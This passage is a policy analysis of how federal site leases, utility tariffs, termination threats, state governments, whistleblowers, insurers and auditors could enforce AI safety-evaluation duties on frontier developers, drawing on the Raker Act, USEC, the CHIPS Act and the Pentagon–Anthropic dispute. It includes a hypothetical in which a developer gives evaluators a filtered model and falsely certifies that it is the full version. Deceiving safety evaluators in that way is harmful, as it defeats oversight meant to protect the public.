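The Interior Department tolerated this for ten years. In 1935 Interior Secretary Harold Ickes ruled the contract illegal, rejecting the argument that PG&E was only the city's agent, according to the Daily Journal. The city kept the arrangement, and the government sued. In 1938 a district judge ordered the city to stop either selling through PG&E or using the federal land to generate and transmit electricity, and gave it six months to comply. An appeals court reversed the order.

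The government won in U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. City and County of San Francisco* (1940). Several parts of the ruling would help a federal landlord with a safety condition:

- Calling PG&E an agent made no difference, because the Court looked at who actually controlled the sale of the power. A developer could not escape a similar condition by relabeling a sublease as a service agreement.
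- The city argued that section 6 was only a promise in a contract, so that the city's fairness defenses could defeat it. The Court held that it was a condition Congress could attach to public land in pursuit of its own policy.
- The Court did not weigh the hardship to the city against the benefit to the public before upholding the order. It was enough that the city had kept the grant while breaking its terms.
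- Officials' earlier tolerance of the contract did not prevent the government from enforcing the act.

The last two points differ from the lease disputes described earlier, in which judges weighed the harm to each side before letting an agency stop a project. They differ because Congress itself wrote the Raker Act condition. The act also required the Attorney General to sue if the Secretary of the Interior asked in writing. An agency that merely put a safety clause in a lease would have neither advantage. Even under the act, enforcement did not begin until a Secretary chose to make the request.

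The victory did not produce the public power system that Congress had wanted. San Francisco had no network of its own for delivering electricity to homes, and its voters rejected bond issues for public power eight times. By the late 1940s Ickes had lost his campaign, and the city kept the land. It eventually satisfied section 6 by using the power for its own services and selling the rest to irrigation districts, which the section allows. PG&E went on supplying San Francisco's homes and businesses.

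The condition therefore remained legally binding, but the city complied in a way that defeated its main purpose. The government could have stopped the city from using federal land for electricity, but it could not make the voters pay for a distribution network. A safety condition on a data center would be easier to satisfy in one respect, because a developer can give an evaluator access to a model without building anything. But it could fail in a similar way if the developer met its wording with tests that revealed little.

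### From a pledge to a binding tariff

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) shows how a voluntary promise about electricity can become one that a utility can enforce. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it in March 2026. They promised to build, bring or buy the new power they need and to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers require. They also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power set aside for them "whether they use the electricity or not."

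By late July more than 200 organizations had joined the pledge, including utilities, data center developers and 23 Republican governors. NextEra and Big Rivers, which are to supply Paducah, are among them. The governors promised to carry out the principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions," according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. The pledge is not legally binding, and Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* found no apparent penalty for breaking it.

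A tariff, by contrast, is a utility's published list of prices and terms. Once the state commission approves it, every customer it covers must accept it to get service. In a statement collected in the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026), Oklahoma Gas & Electric linked its signature to a tariff it had already proposed for large users. Martucci (2026) reports in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that proposed and active tariffs of this kind have increased sharply since early 2025.

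The table compares four of them. Kentucky's details come from POWER, North Carolina's from T&D World's *Duke Energy Reaches Agreement on Data Center Customer Protections in North Carolina*, Oregon's from T&D World's *Pacific Power Data Center Tariff Requires New Large Facilities to Cover Electricity*, and Pennsylvania's from K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026).

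| Tariff | Customers it covers | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Kentucky Power Cooperative | Data centers of 15 megawatts or more | A special contract for each project, with the commission's approval; a dedicated power plan above 250 megawatts | The commission approved it in October 2025 |
| Duke Energy, North Carolina | Customers of 50 megawatts or more that use power steadily | Nonrefundable payments for dedicated equipment; deposits and guarantees for shared upgrades | A settlement that needs the commission's approval |
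| Pacific Power, Oregon | Computing facilities of 20 megawatts or more | Long-term agreements; the customer pays the full cost of its service | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Pennsylvania model tariff | Customers of about 50 megawatts or more, or groups of 100 | At least five years after a ramp-up period; minimum charges even if the customer ends service | Guidance for utilities, which file their own tariffs |

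The pledge is probably only partly responsible for these protections. Duke has required large customers to accept similar ones since 2024, and Oregon passed the law behind Pacific Power's tariff in 2025. The pledge gave political support to terms that utilities already wanted. The terms also have gaps. Under the Duke settlement, a data center that left early would pay only a fraction of what it still owed for shared transmission upgrades, according to WFAE's *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff* (2026).

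Congress may add some pressure. In September 2026, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3 (Center for Data Innovation, *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users*, 2026). The bill would require state commissions to consider a standard under which data centers of 100 megawatts or more pay for the upgrades they cause and provide financial guarantees. Commissions could still reject the standard. Analysts quoted in Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) expected the bill mostly to reinforce what states were already doing.

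### Could safety duties follow the same route?

The White House accord of September 2026 is at the stage the pledge had reached in March. In theory, a utility could write the accord's commitment to an external auditor into a tariff, so that a frontier developer would need an auditor to get power.

Cost terms moved quickly into tariffs because utilities want to recover their spending, commissions exist to set fair rates, and other customers complain if their bills rise. In the Duke case, the state's consumer advocate and the U.S. Department of Defense, which has large bases in North Carolina, joined the settlement. But a utility gains nothing from a model evaluation, and a commission that refused service over one would probably face claims that it had exceeded its powers. Costs are also easier to measure, although even these are disputed. Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from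 Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026) argues that making data centers cover their own costs is not a simple solution.

A state legislature could deal with the question of authority, as Oregon's did for costs. It could require a large data center to hold a certificate from a separate AI safety body before a utility connects it, and to renew the certificate every year. The utility would only have to check that the certificate was valid, much as it might ask for proof of an electrical inspection. If the certificate lapsed, the tariff could require the utility to suspend service after 30 days' notice while still billing minimum charges. The utility would then keep part of its income, and a deposit would protect it if the customer refused to pay.

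A tariff is usually easier to change than a lease because the utility needs the commission's approval but not each customer's agreement. That makes a safety duty easier to add, but a later commission could remove it just as easily. Commissions may also exempt existing customers, as Pennsylvania's model tariff does, and Duke's new terms would not apply to companies that signed by June 1, 2026. Data centers already under contract could therefore be exempt from a duty adopted in 2028.

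The pledge may make this route less useful over time. Minimum payments make a utility more willing to suspend service, but the promise to "build, bring, or buy" new power encourages companies to put generators beside their data centers. A developer that produced all its own electricity might not be a utility customer, in which case a safety duty in a tariff would not apply to it.

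## Would termination or a stranded asset be a believable threat?

Once a data center is running, termination would rarely be a believable threat against a frontier developer. The government would usually lose too much by terminating, and a developer that only rents the building would lose too little. The threat would be stronger if the developer held the lease and had paid for the site, but no frontier developer is known to hold a lease at any of the federal sites. A smaller penalty that the government would almost certainly apply could be a stronger deterrent than termination.

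### When a threat deters

A developer will ignore a threat if it expects the government to back down, so the government has to prefer carrying out the threat to tolerating the breach. The developer must also expect to lose more by breaching the duty than by complying with it. For termination, that means:

p × (U + D) > G

- p is the chance that the government terminates the lease and the termination holds up.
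- U is the developer's unrecoverable investment, meaning whatever it cannot move, sell or use elsewhere. A data center that loses most of its value because its owner can no longer use it where it stands is a stranded asset.
- D is the cost of delay while the developer replaces the lost computing capacity.
- G is the gain from the breach, such as the profit from releasing a model before a required test.

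The chance of termination is probably low because the agency must discover the breach, decide to terminate, and win in court. If the chances of these steps were 80, 20 and 50 percent, the chance of all three would be 8 percent. Those figures are invented, but the history of canceled leases gives little reason to think that an agency would often choose to remove a tenant from a finished site.

### A 1-gigawatt site

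Paducah provides the best public figures for an example. The $100 billion project is planned to have about 1.2 gigawatts of computing capacity when it is complete in 2032 (Tamborrino 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*). At that rate, a 1-gigawatt site would cost about $83 billion. The example assigns 30 percent of this to construction and power and the rest to equipment, following Brookfield's estimate. It splits the 30 percent equally between the buildings and the power plant, in line with RAND's cost comparison.

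The land hardly matters. The lessee only rents it, and 1,200 acres, about the size of the Army's Dugway site, would be worth $24 million at an assumed $20,000 an acre, or about 0.03 percent of the project's cost.

The remaining assumptions are rougher. The lessee loses the full value of the buildings but recovers half the value of the power plant by selling the turbines or the electricity. Moving the computing equipment costs 10 percent of its price. The equipment also sits idle for a year, which costs another 20 percent because it lasts only about five years.

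A developer that rents everything has none of these losses. Its rent is about $12.9 billion a year if that covers the cost of the equipment over five years and of everything else over 20. If it lost the site, the developer would stop paying that rent and look for computing capacity elsewhere. The example assumes that it finds replacement capacity but pays 25 percent more for a year.

| Item | Cost of the item | Loss if the developer is the lessee and owns everything | Loss if the developer rents everything |
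|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Under $0.1 billion | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Buildings | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion | Nothing |
| Power plant | $12.5 billion | $6.3 billion | Nothing |
| Chips and other equipment | $58.3 billion | $5.8 billion | Nothing |
| One year's delay | | $11.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Total (U + D) | | $36.3 billion | $3.2 billion |

Neither total includes the models that the developer has already trained, because it can copy their weights to another data center.

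Suppose that refusing a test lets the developer release a model six weeks earlier and earn an extra $1 billion. With an 8 percent chance of termination, the developer that owns everything expects to lose about $2.9 billion, so it complies. The one that rents expects to lose about $260 million, so it refuses unless it puts the chance of termination above 31 percent. If the early release were worth $4 billion, even certain termination would not deter the developer that rents.

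These results depend heavily on who owns the chips and how scarce computing capacity is. A developer that rented the building but owned the equipment would lose about $17.5 billion. A developer that could not find replacement capacity at any price might fall a generation of models behind its competitors, which could cost it far more than $3.2 billion.

At Piketon, most of the loss from a stranded building would fall on SB Energy, not on its tenant, OpenAI. A lessee in that position has a reason to control its tenant, but the reason may not be strong enough. In the example, a lessee that owned everything would expect to lose $2.9 billion by keeping a developer that refused a test. If it evicted the developer and needed three months to find another tenant, it would lose about $3.2 billion in rent, so it would narrowly prefer to keep the developer and hope that the government did nothing.

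DOE could change this calculation by requiring every sublease to make the developer pay the lessee's losses if the developer's breach causes a termination. The developer would then face a loss close to the one in the owner's column, if it had enough money to pay. A developer would probably resist this term, and a lessee that badly wanted a large tenant might not insist on it unless DOE did.

The developer's potential loss from termination also changes over the life of the lease. It is small before construction begins, peaks around the time the site opens, then falls as the buildings and machines age. But the government also has the most to lose when the site is new and full. It can terminate the lease most easily when there is little on the land, which is also when the threat is much weaker.

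### What termination would cost the government

The lost rent would be a minor concern. Land worth $24 million might bring in $1.2 million a year at 5 percent, although an agency could negotiate a higher rent or a share of the revenue. The lost computing capacity would be a much bigger concern because the government opened these sites to expand American AI. An official who closed one would have to defend taking a gigawatt of capacity out of use.

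On a military base, the landlord may also depend on the tenant for backup power. If the Army terminated the lease and the power plant shut down with the data center, the base would lose that backup power until the Army found another supplier.

The government could also owe damages if a court decided it had no right to terminate. In the example, a 30 percent chance of having to pay for $24.6 billion of stranded investment has an expected cost of about $7.4 billion. DOE would not normally pay such damages from its own budget, so the risk might worry the White House and the Justice Department more than the official who decided to terminate.

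Termination would hurt other people too. The site's workers would lose their jobs, local governments would lose revenue, and a utility might be left with equipment it had built for the campus. A RAND workshop with 14 participants from government and industry included an exercise about disputes at a federally approved data center. The exercise found that local opposition, lawsuits and disagreements over infrastructure could grow into overlapping legal, political and security crises. It did not concern a safety breach, but a sudden termination could set off several of the same disputes.

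The developer's main political argument against termination would probably be that closing a large American data center over a missed test would help Chinese companies catch up. This argument is fairly strong if the developer has merely delivered a model to the evaluators two weeks late, but much weaker if it has failed to protect its model weights, because a Chinese company could benefit directly from stealing them. An agency would therefore find it easier to justify termination over a serious security breach than over a refused evaluation.

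The government also has reasons to carry out the threat. If it did nothing about one tenant's refusal, other tenants would expect the same treatment. DOE might be able to keep the building and lease it to another company, which would save most of the computing capacity. But much of the benefit of a tough reputation would come years later, perhaps under another president, while the officials who terminated the lease would have to deal with the lawsuits and lost jobs immediately.

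### Why a smaller penalty may deter more

An official who would never close a data center over a late evaluation might still suspend one developer's training for a month. In the example, a developer that had to keep paying rent during a suspension would spend about $35 million a day on computing it could not use, or about $1.06 billion over 30 days. If the developer thought there was a 50 percent chance that the agency would impose the suspension and a court would leave it in place, it would expect to lose $530 million, about twice what it expects to lose from the 8 percent chance of termination.

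This assumes that the developer uses the whole site for training. If it mostly ran finished models there for customers, a suspension limited to training would cost it less. The developer could also move some training to another site, which would reduce the penalty further.

An automatic penalty would be more likely to take effect. A lease could state, for example, that a developer may train a new model only while it holds a current certificate from the evaluator. If the developer refused a test, the certificate would expire and the suspension would begin without a decision by DOE. An official who wanted to protect the developer would have to sign a waiver and explain it, whereas under an ordinary termination clause the official could do so by not acting.

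Automatic payments are harder to use because contract law does not let the government charge whatever sum would deter a breach. A rent discount would also be a weak deterrent. If the land brings in $1.2 million a year, a developer that could gain $1 billion from an early release would not worry about losing the entire discount. Unless Congress authorizes larger penalties, the computing time is probably the government's best source of pressure.

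Banks may take a small chance of termination more seriously than the lessee does. An 8 percent chance of a stranded site might be acceptable to a company with ten other data centers, but it would alarm a bank that had lent most of the construction money for this one. The bank might put pressure on the lessee, but it would probably also charge more for the loan. One extra percentage point on $25 billion of debt would cost the lessee $250 million a year, even if nobody broke the lease. A threat that the government is unlikely to carry out can therefore make a federal site more expensive without doing much to improve safety.

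### When the government needed the company

DOE once had a severe remedy against USEC, a formerly government-owned company that leased the uranium enrichment plants at Paducah and Piketon. In a June 2002 agreement, USEC promised to develop a new centrifuge plant and to meet a series of milestones along the way. If it missed them, DOE could take away its access to government centrifuge technology and make it hand over some of its own rights.

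USEC fell years behind, and the two sides repeatedly amended the milestones. In 2012 DOE agreed to contribute up to $280 million to a research program that kept the project going. USEC filed for bankruptcy in 2014. DOE does not appear to have used its strongest remedies, and in 2019 it hired the same company, by then called Centrus, to build a small set of centrifuges at Piketon.

USEC had a great deal to lose, so the threat met the test on the company's side. But DOE wanted an American enrichment technology, and taking the project away would have left the department with unfinished machines and no obvious company to complete them. The precedent is less discouraging for duties that a developer can easily perform. USEC had trouble raising money for its plant, which a penalty would not have fixed, whereas a developer that refuses to hand over a model usually could comply.

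Intel's award under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, followed a similar course. In November 2024, the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion, payable as the company reached milestones at its American factories. Intel then delayed its Ohio factories by several years. In August 2025, the Trump administration used the unpaid part of the award, along with money from a related military program, to buy about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion.

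Intel said the deal also ended the government's right to take back $2.2 billion it had already paid. The amended agreement removed the earlier project milestones but kept some restrictions on how Intel could use the money. The administration had a new policy of owning part of the company and did not accuse Intel of a breach, so this was not a failed attempt at enforcement. Still, the two sides renegotiated the conditions on nearly $8 billion of public money after only about nine months.

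Owning shares also gives the government a reason to avoid harming the company. If the government owned 10 percent of a developer and terminated a lease, and this cost the developer $36 billion, the government's shares might lose about $3.6 billion in value. A government that wants to be able to punish a developer should be cautious about taking shares in it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the government took severe action against a frontier developer, Anthropic, over contract terms. The roles in a safety lease would be reversed, because Anthropic wanted to keep limits on the use of its AI model, Claude, and the Defense Department wanted to remove them. Anthropic had also refused a new term rather than broken its existing contract. The dispute is therefore better evidence of how severely the government will act against a developer than of whether it would enforce a safety duty.

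The department had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall, the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

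On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, and to cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

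Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the first threat. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The department then issued designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

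#### Did the threat work?

The threat was believable, but it did not change Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic estimated in court that reinstating the measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut this. Anthropic still kept the two restrictions, telling the court that removing them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded."

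A company may therefore resist to protect things that have no market price, such as its principles or its reputation with employees and customers. Under a safety lease, a developer that believed in testing would comply without much of a threat, while one that regarded a government test as political interference might refuse even at great expense.

The exclusion also did less financial harm than a court might have expected. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals court noted that Anthropic had been valued at more than $900 billion since its exclusion. A preliminary injunction in California had blocked some of the measures for most of that period, so the valuation does not show what effect all of them together would have had. It still suggests that losing even a very large customer may not be enough to change a leading developer's policy.

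The dispute may have influenced other companies more than it influenced Anthropic. The Defense Department has since signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. But Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that no other vendor had raised its concerns, so those companies might have accepted the department's terms anyway.

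#### What it cost the government

The government found it difficult to stop using Claude. Trump and Hegseth allowed six months for the change, and Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying the military during that time. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic emailed its chief executive about a possible contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

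People familiar with the department's work told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in the fall for intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Claude was part of Maven, the department's main system for organizing intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defense official, said removing such tools once they are part of a system "can be painful." The department confirmed in October, after Hegseth's late-August deadline, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

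The department could bear this cost partly because it had, as Hegseth told Anthropic, "many other vendors to choose from." A landlord can't replace a gigawatt data center in six months, but it may be able to replace the AI developer using it. A threat to exclude one developer and let the lessee find another would therefore be more believable than a threat to end the whole lease, especially while several developers are short of computing capacity.

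#### The two rulings

The courts disagreed about the government's actions, largely because they applied different statutes. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. She also found the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 unlawful. That statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the government's evidence of such a risk was mainly a four-page memo.

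Lin's order does not stop agencies from lawfully ending their contracts with Anthropic. As a landlord, DOE could more easily defend terminating a lease for a documented breach if it did not also tell every other agency and contractor to avoid the developer. If officials publicly attacked the developer's opinions, the developer would have another argument in court.

Within days of the August ruling, Defense Department Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the other statute was still in force.

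On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that designation 2–1. The statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" certain technology. The majority decided that a supplier could fit this definition without a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

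The majority also accepted the department's decision to make a "clean break" instead of reviewing each use of Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the surrounding words in the statute describe hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

The appeals court had already refused in April to pause the designation during the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's description of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," which the court weighed against having judges manage military technology during a war. In the offshore wind cases, by contrast, judges let construction resume within weeks. An agency with a national-security statute and a specific explanation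 may get more deference than one that relies on a broad claim of risk.

DOE probably could not use 41 U.S.C. 4713 to end a lease, because the statute governs what the government and its contractors buy. It might matter indirectly, since a developer that rents space on federal land and also sells models to the government could worry that a lease dispute would hurt its sales. But if the government used its purchasing to punish a company over a lease, it would invite the kind of retaliation claim that succeeded in California.

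Both rulings could still change. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

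Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the California ruling. In October, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported a permanent injunction and no further action in that case. For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but the wider restrictions remain blocked.

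### Other places to build

Termination is a weaker threat to a developer that has alternatives. Before it moves in, the developer can choose a private site with no safety duties. Afterward, it loses less if the government closes one of its sites and it has spare capacity elsewhere. A company that trains all its models on one federal campus would take termination much more seriously than one that uses the campus for a tenth of its work.

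The government can't assume that companies want its land. Proposals for Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee were due by May 29, 2026, and none came. Miller, in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, reports that the Air Force relied on responses from companies in its selection process when it notified the base. The notice gives no reason why the companies didn't submit proposals.

The lack of bids at Arnold is weak evidence of how developers would react to safety duties, because the Air Force's public notice had not proposed any. Companies may have disliked the location, the power supply or the lease terms. But it shows that a federal site can fail to attract a single proposal even without a duty to test models, and an agency at such a site would have almost no bargaining power.

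Other sites should be easier to lease. In RAND's comparison, sites in the Southwest did best in most scenarios, while several in the Northeast were consistently near the bottom. The ranking changed with the size of the project and the cost of borrowing. An agency could ask for more at sites with good access to power. At other sites, it might have to offer extras such as help with a grid connection.

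Suppose a federal site would let a developer start a year sooner than any private alternative. Based on the earlier estimate of what a year's delay costs a renter, that advantage is worth about $3.2 billion. The developer might then accept evaluations that cost it $200 million over the life of the lease, even if the risk of termination added several hundred million dollars to its borrowing costs. If a private site were available on the same schedule, the developer would have little reason to accept either cost.

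## Who could enforce the terms if the agency did not?

Under current law, almost nobody outside the federal government could make a lessee perform a safety duty that DOE or the Army had decided not to enforce. An agency that wanted the duty to be enforced under later leadership could give others the right to enforce it when negotiating the lease, and a state government would probably be the best choice. Congress could go further by putting the duty in a statute and letting others sue to enforce it.

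### Members of the public

A person who did not sign a contract can sometimes enforce it as a third-party beneficiary, someone the two sides meant to benefit. If a woman pays a builder to repair her father's roof, for example, the father may be able to sue over bad work. People who live near a data center, or who fear what its models could do, might argue that DOE required the safety terms for their benefit.

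The main precedent against enforcement by third parties is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Federal law limits what drug makers may charge certain hospitals and clinics, most of which serve the poor. Each manufacturer accepts the limit by signing a standard agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services. Santa Clara County, which ran several of these facilities, sued the drug maker Astra and eight other companies for overcharging. It conceded that the law gave it no right to sue, so it relied on the agreements, which named facilities like its own as the recipients of the lower prices.

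The Court ruled against the county without a dissent. The agreements only repeated duties that the law already imposed, and the companies could not negotiate the terms, so the Court treated a lawsuit to enforce the agreements as a lawsuit to enforce the law itself. The Court also feared that thousands of clinics would bring conflicting cases. It knew that enforcement had been weak, since federal inspectors had estimated overpayments of $3.9 million in a single month. But Congress had responded by strengthening the department's powers, which the Court took as a sign that Congress did not want private lawsuits.

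Outsiders would have a better argument for enforcing a safety duty in a data center lease, because no statute requires that duty and the parties negotiated it themselves. If Congress later required the duty by statute without mentioning private lawsuits, the lessee could rely on the Astra ruling. The statute would make the duty harder to remove but could also make it harder for outsiders to enforce.

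In a footnote, the Court left open whether an agency may expressly authorize outsiders to sue in a contract. It refused only to infer that permission from a contract that showed no intent to grant it. An agency that wanted outside enforcement would therefore need explicit wording, such as: "The lessee owes the duties in this article to the State of Ohio as well as to the United States. The State may sue the lessee to enforce them, whether or not the Department acts. The Department and the lessee may not amend or release them without the State's written consent."

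The last sentence matters because the parties to a contract can normally change a beneficiary's rights until the beneficiary has relied on them, agreed to them at a party's request, or sued. Without it, DOE and the lessee could delete the duty just before Ohio sued.

Giving the right to "any member of the public" would achieve much less. Most people would lack standing to sue over a missed evaluation.

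### Whistleblowers

The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, punishes people who cheat the government out of money. It lets private individuals, often employees, sue on the government's behalf for three times its loss and keep a share. Mann writes in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud* that government contractors regard these plaintiffs as bounty hunters.

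Most False Claims Act cases involve a company that has asked the government for payment, whereas a data center lessee usually pays the government. But the act also covers what lawyers call reverse false claims, which are false statements that help someone avoid paying money owed to the government.

Suppose Millbrook, the lessee in the earlier example, owes DOE $80,000 for each day that evaluators lack the full version of a model. Millbrook's tenant, Quillon, gives them a filtered version and signs a certificate saying it is the full one. An engineer reveals this after 60 days. Millbrook should have paid $4.8 million, so the damages could reach three times that, or $14.4 million. If the engineer pursued the case without the Justice Department, the usual share of 25 to 30 percent would come to at least $3.6 million. Quillon has no contract with DOE, but the act could reach it too, because the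 act's wording appears to cover anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about a debt to the government.

Millbrook might also escape liability if it did not know about the lie. But the U.S. Supreme Court has explained that "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a landlord that avoided asking obvious questions would risk liability.

The debt must exist before anyone can avoid it. In *Simoneaux v. DuPont* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected a worker's claim that the company had avoided environmental penalties by concealing gas leaks, because DuPont owed no penalty until the Environmental Protection Agency imposed one. Similarly, if a lease provides only that DOE "may" charge for a missed evaluation, a company that lies about the evaluation might not be avoiding any debt, so the lease should make the damages due automatically.

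The false statement must also be material, meaning roughly that it could affect the government's decision to pay or collect money. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), usually called *Escobar*. The parents of a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic accused the clinic of billing Medicaid for work by unqualified staff. The Court allowed cases of this kind but set a demanding test for materiality. A requirement is not material just because the government labels it a condition of payment. If the government consistently refuses to pay when it learns of a breach, that supports the whistleblower's case. If it pays in full despite knowing of the breach, the Court considers that "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material.

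DOE's past behavior would therefore affect the engineer's case. If DOE had known about five earlier missed evaluations and never collected the damages, Quillon could argue that its false certificate made no difference. A clause stating that DOE had not waived its rights would not fully answer this argument, because the court would look at what DOE did.

The Justice Department can also take over a whistleblower's case and ask for its dismissal. In *Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that judges should grant such requests in all but exceptional cases. The act is therefore useful when a developer deceives the government, but much less so when an administration knows about the breach and accepts it. Some judges also doubt that the Constitution allows these private lawsuits, and a federal court in Florida ruled in 2024 that it does not.

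### States and local governments

A state could sign the lease alongside DOE, or make its own agreement with the lessee and the developer. A separate agreement would be more secure because DOE would not be a party to it and so could not amend it. Pike County is already negotiating its own terms for the Piketon campus, although a county has less money for lawsuits than a state.

States can also withhold far more than a federal landlord can. Many exempt data center equipment from sales tax. At a rate of 5.75 percent, the exemption for the $58.3 billion of equipment in the earlier 1-gigawatt example would be worth about $3.4 billion, while the land might bring in only $1.2 million a year in rent. A state could require the buyer to repay part of the exemption if it refuses an evaluation. This condition would apply directly to a developer that bought its own chips. A state legislature could put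 the condition in its tax law, which would avoid much of the dispute over penalties in contracts.

If the state imposed the duty by law only on federal sites, the law would be vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Phillips Chemical Co. v. Dumas Independent School District* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas tax that treated companies leasing federal land worse than those leasing state land. A contract is safer because the company has agreed to the duty, and a tax condition is safer if it covers every large data center in the state. A contract would also help at the Army sites where, according to National Law Review, exclusive federal jurisdiction may limit state and local regulation.

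A governor who had worked to attract the data center might be as reluctant as DOE to enforce the duty. But state officials answer to different voters than federal officials do. In November 2026, Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Georgia, Ohio and Texas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Each of those states has at least one site in the federal programs. If Ohio had its own right to enforce a safety duty at Piketon, a developer could avoid enforcement only if both the federal administration and Ohio's attorney general were lenient.

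### Lenders and insurers

A bank can make compliance with the lease's safety terms a condition of its loan to the lessee. If the lessee breaks the condition, the bank can stop advancing money or demand early repayment. This requires no new law, and DOE cannot waive the bank's rights. However, the bank will usually waive them itself if it still expects the lessee to repay the loan.

A lender would also have less reason to insist on compliance if DOE had a record of ignoring breaches. A loan condition therefore strengthens an agency's threat to enforce the terms but is a poor substitute for it.

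An insurer has its own reason to care about safety, whatever DOE does, because it may have to pay the people a model harms. The lease could require the developer to carry liability insurance for models trained at the site, and the insurer could refuse to cover untested models. Nuclear power provides a precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of commercial reactors to carry liability insurance, and their insurers inspect the plants.

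An AI insurer would care only about losses it might have to pay. If the policy covered $1 billion, a disaster costing $50 billion would be no worse for the insurer than one costing $1 billion. The insurer might also care little about harms the developer would not be liable for, such as an attack by someone who had stolen the model. Enforcement by an insurer would also depend on Congress keeping the insurance requirement in place or the parties leaving it in the lease.

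### An independent auditor

The parties can agree that an auditor's finding will trigger a remedy without any decision by the agency. Courts have long enforced similar arrangements. In *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878), a company hauled military supplies at a price that depended on the distance, and the contract let an Army quartermaster fix the distance. When the company objected that his figures were too low, the Supreme Court held that his decision was final unless he had acted fraudulently or made a mistake so gross that it implied bad faith.

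A safety lease could let an outside auditor make the final decision on whether a refused test has triggered an automatic suspension of training. To secure any payment owed for a breach, the lessee could give a trustee a bank's letter of credit. Under the commercial code that the states have adopted, the bank generally has to pay when it receives the documents the letter requires, even if the lessee disputes the breach. But a court can stop the payment for serious fraud. If the required document were the auditor's certificate and the trustee had to present it, DOE could not prevent the payment by doing nothing.

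An automatic remedy makes mistakes expensive. In the earlier example, a full suspension of training cost the developer about $35 million a day, so a wrong finding that took five days to correct would cost it about $175 million. The lease would need a fast appeal to a second expert, and the parties should limit the trigger to facts an auditor can establish reliably, such as whether evaluators received a particular model. A trigger based on whether the model is "safe" would invite a lawsuit every time it was used.

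DOE and the lessee could also agree to dismiss an auditor they disliked, or to amend the clause. Either appointing the auditor for a fixed term or requiring the state's consent to a replacement would help. The trigger would determine whether the developer had lost its right to train, but if the developer ignored the auditor's finding, stopping the training might require a court order. The state or another party would therefore need the right to enforce the finding.

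### Congress

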